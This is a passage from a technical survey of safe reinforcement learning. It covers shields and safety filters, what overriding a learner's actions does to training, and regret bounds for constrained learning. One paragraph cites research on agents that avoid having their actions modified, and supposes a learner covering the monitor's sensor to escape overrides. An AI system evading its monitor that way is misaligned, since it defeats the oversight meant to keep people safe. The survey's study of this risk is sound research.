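Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) assume much less in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*. Their shield starts with no model, not even a list of possible transitions. It records the learner's experience as a tree of action sequences and their results, then merges branches that behave alike into a small automaton. If a drone crashes when it flies east beside one building, and another place has so far produced the same results for the same action sequences, the automaton treats the two as one state. The shield then blocks "east" in both, although the drone has crashed in only one.

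The standard merging algorithm merges two states unless the data contradict it. With little data, it merges safe states with dangerous ones, and the shield blocks actions the learner needs. Waga and colleagues therefore merge two states only if both have produced the same results over a long enough sequence of actions. They also avoid the blocking problem as an optimistic shield does, by treating actions the learner has never tried as safe.

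As with learned recovery policies, the learner may have to fail before the shield can recognise a danger. The safety theorem applies only once the automaton describes the real system correctly. Waga and colleagues point out that the shield's interventions may prevent it from ever getting the data it needs. They argue that the shield still becomes safe in the limit if the learner eventually tries every action the shield allows and the episodes are long enough to reach every state.

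The learner with this shield had the fewest bad training episodes in each of seven simulated tasks, with 30 runs per task. In a car-racing task, it had about 77 percent fewer than an unshielded learner. In a grid shared with a second robot, the average number of bad episodes fell only from 6,996 to 5,623, and the finished controllers were safe in 73 percent of test episodes, compared with 80 percent without the shield. Waga and colleagues think the merging probably blocked some useful exploration there.

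They also compared their shield with an older method, *safe padding*, which counts a state as safe only if every action there is harmless. This standard is so strict that the method often can't recommend any action, and the learner then explores as if it had no shield. An overly pessimistic shield can therefore fail to protect the learner, as well as keep it from making progress.

The automaton has no probabilities, so Waga and colleagues removed hidden randomness from their tasks. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) learn a probabilistic model instead. Their training shield also treats unknown actions as harmless, but the final shield treats them as unsafe. This is sensible because a finished controller no longer needs to collect data. Unlike Brorholt and colleagues, they keep random exploration behind the shield.

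### Filters that avoid uncertain regions

Counting transitions doesn't work for a continuous system, which almost never visits exactly the same state twice. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) instead measure a learned model's uncertainty by how much several neural networks disagree, as SOOPER does. They consider the model reliable where the disagreement is small. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, trains a safety filter entirely inside this learned model. The filter earns 1 point for every step in which the simulated system stays safe and within the reliable region. If the system becomes unsafe or leaves that region, the simulation ends with a penalty of 100 points.

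The filter cuts off part of the range of possible actions. For a cart balancing a pole, where the force can be anything from −1 to 1, it might allow only forces above 0.3 and replace any other choice with the nearest allowed one. A further penalty discourages the filter from cutting off more than necessary. The learner then trains with the filter in place, partly in the model and partly on the real system. The real data improve the model, which enlarges the reliable region, so the next filter can be less strict.

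Dyna-SAuR is as pessimistic as a robust shield because it treats uncertainty as a failure, and it takes no random actions that bypass the filter. The reliable region can still grow because neural networks generalise, so data from near its edge can improve predictions just beyond it. In the cart-pole task, the goal was far outside the initial region, and the learner reached it with at most one failure in each of ten runs. Checks of five successive models on two slices of the state space support this explanation. Every prediction inside the reliable region was accurate to within 0.01, and the models were also accurate well outside it, so the filter was stricter than necessary.

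Eisele and colleagues also tested Dyna-SAuR on a simulated two-legged walker with 17 state variables. In both tasks, it had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the three methods they compared it with. But the walker's reliable region grew less than the cart's, and its reward soon stopped improving. They list the region's slow expansion in such large systems as a limitation.

The failure counts also leave out the initial data that Dyna-SAuR needs to build its first reliable region, which took 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for the walker. Eisele and colleagues collected these steps without safety constraints, using a stabilising controller and replacing every second action with a random one. The other methods had the same number of uncounted steps, so the comparison is fair, but a real walking robot would have to get through those 4 million steps without a safety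 filter.

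## What overriding does to the learner

When a monitor overrides a learner, the learner proposes one action but observes the results of another. Engineers have to decide which action the software records and whether to penalize the learner for the override.

### Which action gets the credit

Most reinforcement learning algorithms learn from records of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Suppose a drone can take a detour, which earns a reward of 5, or a shortcut, which could end in a crash. Whenever the learner proposes the shortcut, the monitor makes the drone fly the detour instead.

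| Recorded action | Penalty for an override | Learned value of the shortcut | Learned value of the detour | What the learner proposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | None | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Proposed | 1 | 4 | 5 | Detour |
| Executed | None | Stays at its starting value | 5 | Depends on the starting value |

With the monitor on, all three drones always fly the detour. Without the monitor, the first would take the shortcut about half the time and the second would avoid it. The third has learned nothing about the shortcut and would take it every time if the shortcut's value had started at 10. Adding a penalty when the executed action is recorded would be a mistake, because the penalty would lower the learned value of the detour.

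The penalty needed also depends on how well the fallback performs. If the fallback landed the drone for a reward of 1, the first learner would value the shortcut at 1 and avoid it without any penalty. If the fallback flew the detour better than the learner can and earned 6, the learner would do best by proposing the shortcut to make the fallback take over. Only a penalty above 1 would prevent this.

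If the software records only executed actions, the shortcut's count *N* stays at zero and its upper confidence bound stays infinite, so an optimistic learner proposes the shortcut on every delivery. With the fallback that lands the drone, each delivery would earn 1 instead of 5. If the software records proposals, *N* grows and the bound eventually falls below the detour's.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found that some standard algorithms completely ignore modifications to their actions, while others try, to varying degrees, to avoid modifications that reduce reward. Avoiding overrides is useful if the learner does it by acting safely. But if a learner could also avoid them by covering the monitor's sensor, an algorithm that ignores overrides would be the better choice.

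### The filter as part of the environment

Oh and colleagues prove that overriding need not reduce the reward a learner eventually reaches. They treat the safety filter as part of the environment. When the learner proposes action *a* in state *s*, the filter turns it into φ(*s*, *a*), and the learner receives the resulting reward and next state. The software records the proposal and charges no penalty. The argument has four steps:

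1. The system starts in the maximal controlled-invariant set, and the filter keeps it there whatever the learner proposes. Training is therefore safe.
2. If the dynamics, rewards and filter never change, a given proposal in a given state always has the same expected reward and the same chances of each next state. The learner therefore faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and an algorithm that converges in such problems also converges here.
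3. A perfect filter leaves every safe action alone and replaces every unsafe one with a safe one. Choosing the best proposal therefore amounts to choosing the best safe action *b*:

   maxₐ { *r*(*s*, φ(*s*, *a*)) + γ E[*V*(*s*′)] } = max over safe *b* of { *r*(*s*, *b*) + γ E[*V*(*s*′)] }

The best value *V*(*s*) must equal this maximum in every state. With γ below 1, only one bounded *V* does, so the best achievable reward is the same in both problems. If the learner's policy is within ε of the best in the filtered problem, it is therefore also within ε of the best safe policy when it runs behind the same filter.

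The last step applies only to the policy and filter together. For example, the first drone in the table fully meets the theorem's standard, but without its monitor it would take the risky shortcut about half the time.

### How much the premises ask for

The theorem requires a perfect filter, which engineers can't compute for most robots. The filter must also rule out failure completely. If the disturbances are normally distributed, as in SOOPER's proof, any action might lead to failure, so the maximal set is empty.

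An imperfect filter reduces the learner's final reward only if it blocks an action that the best safe policy would take. Suppose a car in fog can see 40 m of clear road ahead and earns reward for distance travelled. Its filter is designed for braking at 5 m/s², so it limits the car to √(2 × 5 × 40) = 20 m/s. If the car can really brake at 8 m/s², it could safely drive at √(2 × 8 × 40), or about 25.3 m/s. The learner converges to the best policy that the filter allows, which covers 21 percent less distance than the best safe policy. If the road has a speed limit of 18 m/s, the same filter doesn't reduce the distance, because the best safe policy stays below 20 m/s.

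The argument requires that nothing change over time, so it does not cover shields and filters that relax as data arrive. If such a filter eventually stops changing, the argument applies from then on, but the learner converges to the best policy under that final filter.

The theorem also gives no rate of convergence. Suppose eight of a car's ten actions are unsafe, and the filter replaces each of them with braking, one of the two safe actions. A learner that proposes actions at random brakes 90 percent of the time and tries the other safe action 10 percent. With a preemptive shield, which offers only the safe actions, it would try each half the time. Both learners may converge to the same policy, but the first gets much less data about the alternative to braking.

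### Tests with approximate filters

Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. In one task, a small car had to reach a goal without touching four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the other, it had to drive fast along a circle inside a walled square. They compared two filters that used the same learned fallback. One relied on a neural network's estimate of how safe a state was, while the other simulated the fallback for up to 100 steps and checked that the car could stop safely.

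The simulating filter allowed no violations in five runs of each task. The network-based filter allowed some, but fewer than either unfiltered method. The unfiltered methods were SAC, with each episode ending at a violation, and CPO, a standard method for constrained problems. The filtered learners also used SAC. On the goal task, the filtered learners and unfiltered SAC reached similar rewards, and CPO eventually caught up. On the circle task, the learner with the simulating filter learned fastest and ended with the highest reward. A filter can't raise the best achievable reward, so this learner must have learned better in the time available, probably because the filter prevented unproductive crashes.

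These counts cover only the task policy's training. The fallback had already trained for 2 million steps, while the learner trained for 100,000 to 150,000. The team chose the network-based filter's threshold by trying several values and keeping the one with the best reward and fewest violations. The results show that imperfect filters can be permissive enough for two simple driving tasks.

### Values of actions that never ran

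If the software records only executed actions, the values of blocked actions are never corrected, and the errors can spread to other states. Suppose a drone is one step away from choosing between a shortcut, which the shield blocks, and a detour, with γ = 0.9 and no reward for the step. The detour is worth 5, and the shortcut has an untested estimate of 8. An ordinary update uses the highest action value in the next state, so it rates the drone's current position at 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. The drone can only take the detour, so the correct value is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The drone would therefore choose this route over another worth 6.

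Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GUARDIAN*, restrict the update to actions that the monitor would allow:

new estimate = *r* + γ × max over allowed *a*′ of *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

They prove that repeated updates with this restriction still converge. Oh and colleagues' theorem doesn't need the restriction, because their learner records the actions it proposes and so learns what happens after an override. Both approaches are consistent. The error comes from recording executed actions but updating as if every action were available.

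The restriction doesn't fully solve the problem, because the learner in *GUARDIAN* still chooses its proposals using all the values, including the untested 8. It may therefore keep proposing the shortcut. The monitor then executes the allowed action closest to the proposal, which may not be the best one.

In six Atari games, removing the restriction while keeping the monitor lowered the score by 13 to 33 percent. In Breakout and Qbert, the score fell slightly below the score with no monitor (416 against 434 in Breakout, and 13,478 against 13,867 in Qbert). These are single scores with no measure of spread, so they are only weak evidence that a monitor with the wrong update can be worse than none.

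### Taking the monitor away

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 learners to find out whether they come to depend on overrides. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions, with a speed limit that tightens near the target. They trained ten learners in each setup, then tested each one for 100 episodes with the monitor on and 100 with it off.

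The table shows results for two-dimensional docking with PPO, an algorithm that learns only from data just collected with its current policy. In every row, the software recorded the proposed action.

| Override | Docked with no penalty, on → off | Docked with penalty, on → off | Steps over the speed limit per episode, with penalty, off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the action, formula for the safe set | 85% → 83% | 88% → 89% | 1 |
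| Replaces the action, simulated fallback | 92% → 34% | 73% → 46% | 148 |
| Adjusts the action, formula for the safe set | 96% → 23% | 93% → 80% | 153 |
| Adjusts the action, simulated fallback | 96% → 19% | 95% → 77% | 156 |

Without a penalty, learners of all four kinds broke the speed limit for more than 110 steps per episode once the monitor was off. Even the group that still docked 83 percent of the time had not learned the limit. With a penalty, only the group in the first row learned it. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that filters that adjust actions intervene earlier, so the learner explores less for itself. This can't explain the poor result in the second row, since that monitor also intervenes only at the last moment. In three dimensions, learners trained with the same kind of monitor and a penalty docked 92 percent of the time after the monitor was removed.

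The penalty was 0.001 per override, compared with a reward of 1 for docking, so 200 overrides added up to a penalty of just 0.2. A larger penalty might have reduced the dependence, but the study didn't vary it.

Chance also affects these figures. Four further groups trained identically, without a monitor and with a penalty for breaking the speed limit, yet they docked in 68 to 93 percent of episodes with the monitor off, so smaller gaps in the table mean little. All four groups exceeded the speed limit for only about one step per episode, so chance is a much less likely explanation for the gap between 1 and 150 steps.

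Recording the executed action worked badly with PPO. In two-dimensional docking, PPO learners trained this way almost never docked, with or without the monitor. On the pendulum, they scored about 851 out of 1,000 with the monitor and 307 without it. One likely reason is that PPO's update assumes the current policy chose the recorded actions, which is false after an override. SAC can learn from stored actions that its policy didn't choose, and it scored about 984 on the pendulum with or without the monitor.

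Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, removed the shield partway through training. Their learners could observe only part of each of the six grid worlds, and the shield offered them only safe actions. An unshielded learner broke the safety rules in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, and a fully shielded one never did.

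When Carr and colleagues switched the shield off abruptly after 1,000 episodes, the learner had 1,867 violations. That is about 47 percent of the remaining episodes, compared with 63 percent for a learner that never had a shield. When they applied the shield with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0, the learner had 27. The shield was still partly on for some of that time, so the tests after training are a fairer comparison. In those tests, the learner had 502 violations after abrupt removal and 5 after gradual removal, while the learner that never had a shield had 1,023.

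A learner that can choose only safe actions, like the third drone in the first table, gets no data about unsafe ones. Removing the shield gradually lets a few dangerous actions through, so the learner finds out how much harm they do while the shield still blocks most of them. But it finds out by failing, so gradual removal makes sense only if the shield is too strict or failures do little harm.

### Whether the override itself helps

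The learners in Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), *Learning When to Act*, choose both a command and how long to hold it. Longer intervals reduce communication, but the system may become unstable before the next command. If a simple prediction shows danger, the monitor substitutes a standard controller at the shortest interval, and the learner receives a penalty of 100.

Haroon and colleagues removed the monitor and its penalty together. The average interval fell by 31 percent for a pendulum, 46 percent for a cart-pole and 21 percent for a drone moving in a vertical plane. This doesn't show whether removing the override or removing the penalty shortened the intervals. A second comparison comes closer to separating these effects, because it replaced the override with an automatically adjusted penalty. The intervals were then 21 to 52 percent shorter than with the override, but up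 to 35 percent of steps broke the safety condition.

In the docking study, by contrast, learners that were penalized for violations and never overridden were consistently among the best. Part of the difference comes from how the learners were tested. Hamilton and colleagues judged them mainly by how they performed with the monitor off, while Haroon and colleagues kept it on for the learners that had trained with it. A policy that relies on overrides does well only when the monitor is on. But even the results of *Learning When to Act* vary. On a drone moving in three dimensions, a SAC learner with only the adjustable penalty matched the one with the override and had no violations.

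The two studies do conflict on algorithms. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that PPO benefits more from overrides than SAC does. In *Learning When to Act*, PPO reached an average interval of only about 0.09 seconds on the pendulum, compared with 0.397 for DQN, which reuses stored experience as SAC does. Haroon and colleagues think stored experience makes it easier to learn from rare, large penalties.

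Neither study is conclusive. The docking rewards were chosen with PPO in mind, and SAC docked in at most 6 percent of two-dimensional test episodes in any configuration. The penalty was also 0.001 in the docking tasks but 100 in the later study. A fair test would tune the rewards for each algorithm and vary the penalty.

### Telling the learner about the filter

Mohnot, Helten and colleagues (2026), in *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*, found that training behind a filter was not enough for humanoid robots, although the theorem of Oh and colleagues suggests that it would be. They took two neural networks, TWIST2 and SONIC, that had already learned to make a robot follow a reference movement, and trained each one further in simulated scenes with obstacles. A barrier filter adjusted the robot's commands in every test, whether or not it had been on during training.

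| Further training | TWIST2: time in violation | TWIST2: tracking error | SONIC: time in violation | SONIC: tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 23.8% | 4.1 cm | 20.5% | 7.1 cm |
| With the filter | 19.3% | 3.8 cm | 14.2% | 12.6 cm |
| With the filter and penalties | 15.5% | 5.5 cm | 13.4% | 13.6 cm |
| With the filter and information about constraints | 5.0% | 3.5 cm | 12.4% | 12.5 cm |
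| With all three (CoFiT) | 1.7% | 4.3 cm | 11.3% | 13.1 cm |

The violations remain because this filter relaxes its conditions when it can't satisfy them all, and because its model of the robot isn't exact.

If a ball is just to the left or right of the path of the robot's hand, the original network proposes the same movement in both cases until the filter intervenes, because it has no information about the ball. A penalty indicates that something was wrong but not which way to move. CoFiT therefore gives the network the distance to the nearest constraint, the robot's speed towards it, the changes of command that would lead away from it, and a short history of the filter's corrections.

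This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the filter's response depends only on the state the learner observes. Here the response also depended on obstacles that the network couldn't observe. In the docking tasks, the learner observed the full state, which may be why a penalty alone worked so well there.

Mohnot and colleagues also tested a real robot that had to reach towards a basketball blocking its path, with ten trials for each network and method. CoFiT cut TWIST2's time in violation from 47 to 8 percent. Operators stopped the robot in five trials without CoFiT because it was thrashing, and in none with it. For SONIC, the time in violation fell only from 7.6 to 5.2 percent, and the tracking error rose from 5.5 to 12.2 cm. The comparison networks in these trials had trained without a filter, so only the simulations show how much the extra information adds to training with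 a filter.

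## What safety constraints cost in regret

Oh and colleagues proved that a learner behind a perfect filter can eventually match the best safe policy, but their theorem doesn't bound how much reward the learner loses while learning. Regret measures this loss relative to the best policy that meets the safety constraint.

Even with no constraint, a good learner's worst-case regret grows like √*K*, where *K* is the number of episodes, so its average loss per episode shrinks like 1/√*K*. A safety constraint can add regret that eventually stops growing, or it can multiply the √*K* term. The difference matters in long runs. An extra 1,000 units of regret is negligible over a million episodes, but if a constraint triples the √*K* term, the learner needs nine times as many episodes to reach the same average loss.

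### Saving up for a trial

The simplest case defines safety in terms of reward, without a separate safety cost. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) studies a repeated choice among options where the learner's total reward may never fall more than a fraction α below what a known baseline would have earned.

Suppose a drone's usual route earns 0.5 per delivery and α = 0.1. After *n* usual deliveries and one trial of a new route that earns nothing, the total is 0.5*n*. The rule requires at least 0.9 × 0.5 × (*n* + 1), so the drone must make at least nine usual deliveries before the trial. If the trial earns 0.8 instead, the total after ten deliveries is 5.3 and the requirement is 4.5, so the drone can run another trial immediately.

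Suppose the best route earns 0.8 and the drone needs 100 trials that earn nothing to find it. The drone may have to make 900 deliveries by the usual route to offset those trials. Each of these deliveries earns 0.3 less than the best route would, for a total loss of 270. Once the drone has found the best route, the rule no longer restricts it, so this loss stops growing. With α = 0.01, each trial requires 99 usual deliveries, and the loss rises to 2,970.

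Garcelon and colleagues (2020) extended the idea to reinforcement learning, where switching back to the baseline policy doesn't return the learner to where it was. Suppose a one-step trial leaves the drone on the far side of the city, and the baseline policy then needs four steps without reward to bring it home. The drone must first take 45 usual steps, instead of nine, to earn enough reward to offset all five steps without any. If it can't get home at all, no amount of reward earned beforehand is enough if the run is long. Most of the theory avoids this problem by assuming that every episode starts afresh.

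### A budget for every episode

In a constrained problem, the learner usually can't save unused budget for later episodes. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways to treat violations. Suppose the budget is 10 and the learner alternates between policies with expected costs of 8 and 12. The net violation is zero, because the episodes under budget offset those over it. If only the excesses count, the violation grows by 2 every second episode. The strictest standard allows no episode with an expected cost above 10, which rules out this learner.

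A learner that is optimistic about both reward and cost, such as OptCMDP, has regret and total excess that both grow like √*K*. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, reduced the violation to zero, with high probability, for a learner that knows one safe policy and its expected cost. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, does the following before each episode:

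1. It estimates the transition probabilities, rewards and costs from all earlier episodes.
2. It raises each estimated reward and each estimated cost by a margin that shrinks as 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of visits to that state and action at that step of the episode.
3. If the safe policy's cost, with the margins included, is at least halfway from its true cost to the budget, the learner runs the safe policy.
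4. Otherwise, it runs the policy with the highest raised reward among those whose raised cost is within the budget.

The third step can last a very long time. In one test in *DOPE*, a media player with room for 20 packets chooses between a fast and a slow connection at each of ten steps. It may use the fast connection at most five times per episode on average, and the known safe policy uses it once. For a run of a million episodes and δ = 0.05, the formulas for OptPess-LP require about 32 million visits to each state and action that the safe policy normally uses, even if the estimates are exactly right. Each episode provides at most one visit per step, so the learner would run the safe policy for all million episodes.

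DOPE uses smaller margins that depend on how uncertain each transition is. In this task, the number of stored packets changes by at most one per step, so there are few possible next states, and about 230,000 visits would be enough. Besides raising the rewards, DOPE chooses the most favourable transition model in the confidence set, and this second kind of optimism gives the learner more reason to explore. In the experiments, DOPE's regret had begun to level off towards √*K* growth while OptPess-LP was still losing reward at a constant rate. Neither violated the constraint. OptCMDP's regret levelled off fastest, but the algorithm violated the constraint substantially.

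The leading terms of the three main regret bounds are, for *S* states, *A* actions, *H* steps per episode and a *safety gap* *g*, the distance between the budget and the safe policy's cost:

- OptPess-LP: *H*³ √(*S*³*AK*) / *g*
- DOPE: *H*³ *S* √(*AK*) / *g*
- DOPE+, the improved version by Yu and colleagues: *H*^2.5 *S* √(*AK*) / *g*

For the media player, the second bound is about 4.6 times lower than the first, and the third is about 3.2 times lower than the second, ignoring constants and logarithms. The last improvement comes from a tighter margin. DOPE allows for the largest possible change in later costs after every step, but these changes can't all be large in the same episode, so Yu and colleagues bound the combined variance of the changes instead.

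They also found a minor flaw in DOPE. The proof assumes that the margins never grow as data arrive, but they can grow because they depend on observed frequencies. A slightly larger margin fixes this.

In a test with three states, 30 steps per episode and 200,000 episodes, DOPE+ had lower regret than DOPE, and neither violated the constraint. But the proof doesn't cover this run, because the experiment must have used much smaller constants than the theorem does. The theorem's margin includes a term of 10⁴*H*²*S*² times a squared logarithm, divided by the number of visits. Even for an action taken in every episode, this term would add more than 100,000 to the estimated cost of a single step, while the budget for a whole episode is below 30.

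### Why a small gap slows learning

All three bounds contain 1/*g*. To see why, suppose a drone has a wear budget of 10 per delivery. The best policy uses all of it and earns 90, while the known safe policy earns 40. The learner adds a margin ε for uncertainty to its estimate of the best policy's wear, so the estimate is 10 + ε and the policy is not yet allowed.

However, the drone could toss a biased coin before each delivery and fly the best policy with probability *p* and the safe one otherwise. The safe policy costs 10 − *g*, so this mixture is within the budget if

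*p*(10 + ε) + (1 − *p*)(10 − *g*) ≤ 10

which gives *p* ≤ *g*/(*g* + ε). The drone must therefore fly the safe policy in a share ε/(*g* + ε) of deliveries, and it loses 50 each time. When ε is small, the average loss is about 50ε/*g*. Halving the gap doubles it.

The table assumes that ε = 5/√*k* at delivery *k* and that the safe policy earns 40 in every row.

| Safe policy's cost | Gap *g* | Safe deliveries when ε = 0.5 | Loss over 10,000 deliveries | Loss over 1 million deliveries |
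|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 9% | 9,500 | 99,000 |
| 9 | 1 | 33% | 42,000 | 490,000 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 83% | 225,000 | 4.2 million |

In the first row, regret grows about tenfold when the number of deliveries grows a hundredfold, consistent with √*K* growth. Regret in the last row grows faster because the margin is larger than the gap for the first 2,500 deliveries.

The learner can't run this mixture because it doesn't know the best policy. Liu and colleagues use the mixture in their proof to show that the allowed set contains a good policy. The usual proof for optimistic learners relies on the chosen policy looking at least as good as the best one, but here the best one may be outside the allowed set. OptPess-LP therefore adds a bonus to its reward estimates that is large enough to make up for the mixture's loss. This bonus is proportional to 1/*g*, and the regret from overrating policies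 grows with it.

OptPess-LP also incurs a one-time regret of order 1/*g*². It applies its margins even to the safe policy, whose cost it knows, and it can't try anything else until the margins fall below half the gap *g*. With a margin of 5/√*k*, that takes 4 deliveries for a gap of 5, 100 for a gap of 1, and 10,000 for a gap of 0.1.

A safe policy with a small gap can still lose little, because the loss also depends on the policy's reward. A safe policy with cost 9 and reward 86 loses only about (90 − 86)/1 = 4 units of reward per unit of ε, while the one with cost 5 and reward 40 loses about (90 − 40)/5 = 10. The bounds leave out this effect because they replace the actual reward difference, such as the 50 in the second case, with the largest possible difference. The effect may explain why safe policies closer to the limit led to somewhat lower regret in *DOPE*, which seems to contradict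 the bound.

### How much of the slowdown is unavoidable

*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) shows that a learner can reduce the factor 1/*g* on the √*K* term if a safer policy exists, but only down to a limit, so the factor is not just a weakness of the proofs. In the paper, ρ is the largest gap of any policy, which may be much larger than *g*, the gap of the policy the learner starts with.

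The limit comes from the mixing argument in reverse. Suppose the most rewarding action has exactly the permitted cost. In *K* episodes, the learner can't reliably distinguish this case from one where the action's cost is about 1/√*K* too high. It has to be safe in both cases, so in every episode it must give a probability of about 1/(ρ√*K*) to safer, less rewarding actions. The total loss over *K* episodes is of order √*K*/ρ. The theorem is for rewards that may change arbitrarily between episodes, but this argument also works when they are fixed.

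Their algorithm, MA-OPS, reaches this limit, apart from logarithmic factors, by first looking for a safer policy. It computes an optimistic estimate of ρ and the policy that seems to achieve it, then evaluates that policy pessimistically. Until the policy has a certified gap of at least half the estimate, MA-OPS mixes it with the original safe policy, using a coin toss like the one above. The new policy then becomes the baseline for ordinary learning. The total regret is of order

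√*K*/ρ + 1/(*g*ρ)

so the original gap affects only the one-off cost. Zuo and Stradi prove that this cost is unavoidable too. While the learner doesn't know which of two actions is the safer one, it can give them a combined probability of only about *g*/ρ, and each trial provides an amount of information proportional to ρ². It therefore needs about 1/(*g*ρ) episodes to find out.

In the drone example, suppose the known policy has a gap of 0.1 but another policy has a gap of 5. MA-OPS would find a policy with a gap of at least 2.5. If that policy also earns 40, the loss over a million deliveries falls from 4.2 million to about 200,000, plus the loss during the search.

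Choosing randomly between the new policy and the safe one meets the budget only on average. If the new policy might cost 30, the safe one costs 5 and the budget is 10, the drone may fly the new policy in one delivery out of five. An average guarantee is acceptable when the cost measures wear, but not when it measures crashes.

The permanent slowdown arises because the best policy uses the whole budget, so even a tiny uncertainty about its cost means it might exceed the budget. Zuo and Stradi note that earlier work on repeated choices obtained lower regret when the best action had a known positive safety margin. Once the uncertainty is smaller than that margin, the constraint no longer keeps the learner from choosing the best action.

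### When every step must be safe

*A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) requires the safety value of every transition to stay below a limit, so a safe episode can't compensate for a dangerous one. The learner is given one safe policy and the set of next states each action can lead to. It works backwards to rule out unsafe actions, much as a game-based shield does.

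One argument is that no safe algorithm can have regret that grows more slowly than the number of steps if it doesn't know which states each action can lead to. If it wrongly assumes that the best action can lead to danger, it may never try that action. If it overlooks a dangerous state that an action can lead to, it may end up there.

Their lower bound on the regret of any safe algorithm is

max{ *dH*√*K* / (16√2), *H* / (24Δ²) }

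where *d* is the number of features that describe a transition and Δ is a safety gap, reduced to allow for differences between possible next states. With *d* = 4, *H* = 10 and Δ = 0.01, the second term is about 4,200, and it is the larger of the two until about 5.6 million episodes. After that, the ordinary cost of learning is larger.

Shi and colleagues conclude that regret must depend on Δ, but their lower bound shows this only for a one-time addition to regret. Their algorithm, LSVI-NEW, has a regret bound of order *H*³√(*d*³*K*)/Δ, so a smaller Δ raises the bound throughout learning. The two results leave open whether a better algorithm could limit the effect of Δ to a one-time addition under this kind of constraint.

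### Learning with no known safe policy

Without a known safe policy, a learner can't guarantee that its first episode will be safe. Liu and colleagues' second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, requires only the cost of some safe policy, not the policy itself. It tightens the budget by a margin that shrinks over time, roughly as 1/√*k*, and raises the penalty on cost whenever the estimated cost exceeds the tightened budget. The total net violation stays below a constant, however long the algorithm runs.

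That constant can be enormous. In the media player task, the decaying margin falls below half the gap only after about 48 billion episodes, and the theorem's bound allows violations in all of them. Because the count is net, episodes under the constraint's limit also offset episodes over it.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) adds up the excess at every step, so steps below the limit do not offset steps above it. The paper proves that any algorithm whose regret is low enough on every problem must, on some problem, have a total violation of order √(*ST*), where *T* is the total number of steps. Suppose a state's cost is 0.02 above the limit and each measurement has a standard deviation of 1. The learner needs about 2,500 visits to tell that the state is unsafe, and by then its total excess is about 50. Halving the excess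 per visit quadruples the number of visits needed, so the total excess doubles.

The algorithm SUCBVI matches this lower bound in its dependence on *S* and *T*. It is optimistic about safety, treating states as safe until it has evidence otherwise, and it avoids any state from which it can no longer rule out danger. If every unsafe state exceeds the limit by a clear amount, the violation stops growing, apart from logarithmic factors. This is the more relevant result for crashes, which are easy to recognise. But the learner still discovers each dangerous transition by making it, and the bound allows for up to *S*²*AH* such discoveries, or 16,000 for 20 states, four actions and ten steps.

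Xiong and colleagues also show that limiting violations can make an easy problem hard. They construct a set of problems on which an unconstrained learner has regret well below √*T*. Any algorithm whose violations grow no faster than *T*^(1−*δ*), for some fixed *δ* > 0, must have regret of order √(*HST*) on at least one of them.

A constraint can also make learning easier. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, point out that removing unsafe actions may also remove random events that make rewards hard to estimate. If the only gusty route in a city is forbidden, the drone has less randomness to average out. Their algorithm, SVAE, has regret of order

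√(*SAHK* × Var) + *S*√(*AH*³ min{*K*, *C*}) + *S*²*AH*²

Var is the largest variance in total reward under any safe policy, and *C* measures how hard it is to identify the unsafe actions. An action whose cost exceeds the limit by 0.1 adds 1/0.1² = 100 to *C*. An action that is harmless in itself but has a 1 percent chance of leading to a dead end with a complexity of 100 adds 100/0.01 = 10,000.

The second term stops growing once *K* exceeds *C*, so learning which actions are unsafe adds only a bounded amount of regret. The variance term keeps growing unless safe policies have no randomness in their rewards. Zuo and colleagues prove that some dependence on both quantities is unavoidable.

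### The guarantees side by side

The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the size of the problem, and assumes gaps below 1. All the guarantees hold with high probability.

| Algorithm | Constraint | Safety knowledge needed | Violation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | Average cost per episode | None | √*K* | √*K* |
| OptPess-LP, DOPE, DOPE+ | Average cost per episode | A safe policy and its cost | None | √*K*/*g* + 1/*g*² |
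| OptPess-PrimalDual | Average cost, net over all episodes | The cost of some safe policy | Constant | √*K*/*g* + 1/*g*² |
| MA-OPS, changing rewards | Average cost per episode | A safe policy and a bound on its cost | None | √*K*/ρ + 1/(*g*ρ) |
| LSVI-NEW | Every step | A safe way of acting and all possible next states | None | √*K*/Δ |
| SUCBVI | Every step | None | √*K*, or constant if unsafe states are clearly unsafe | √*K* |
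| SVAE | Every step | None | √*K*, or constant if unsafe costs are clearly too high | √(*K* × Var) + one-off cost |

SUCBVI's regret has no 1/*g* factor, but that doesn't make it the better algorithm, because it can violate safety constraints while learning what is unsafe. The violation column also mixes different quantities. In the rows for average costs, "None" means that no policy's expected cost exceeds the budget, though the cost of an individual episode still can. For LSVI-NEW, it means that no step breaks the limit.

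All of these algorithms except MA-OPS also assume that rewards follow fixed distributions, and all except LSVI-NEW keep separate counts for every state and action. SOOPER's regret bound, by contrast, covers continuous systems.

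## When the statistical assumptions behind a certificate are wrong

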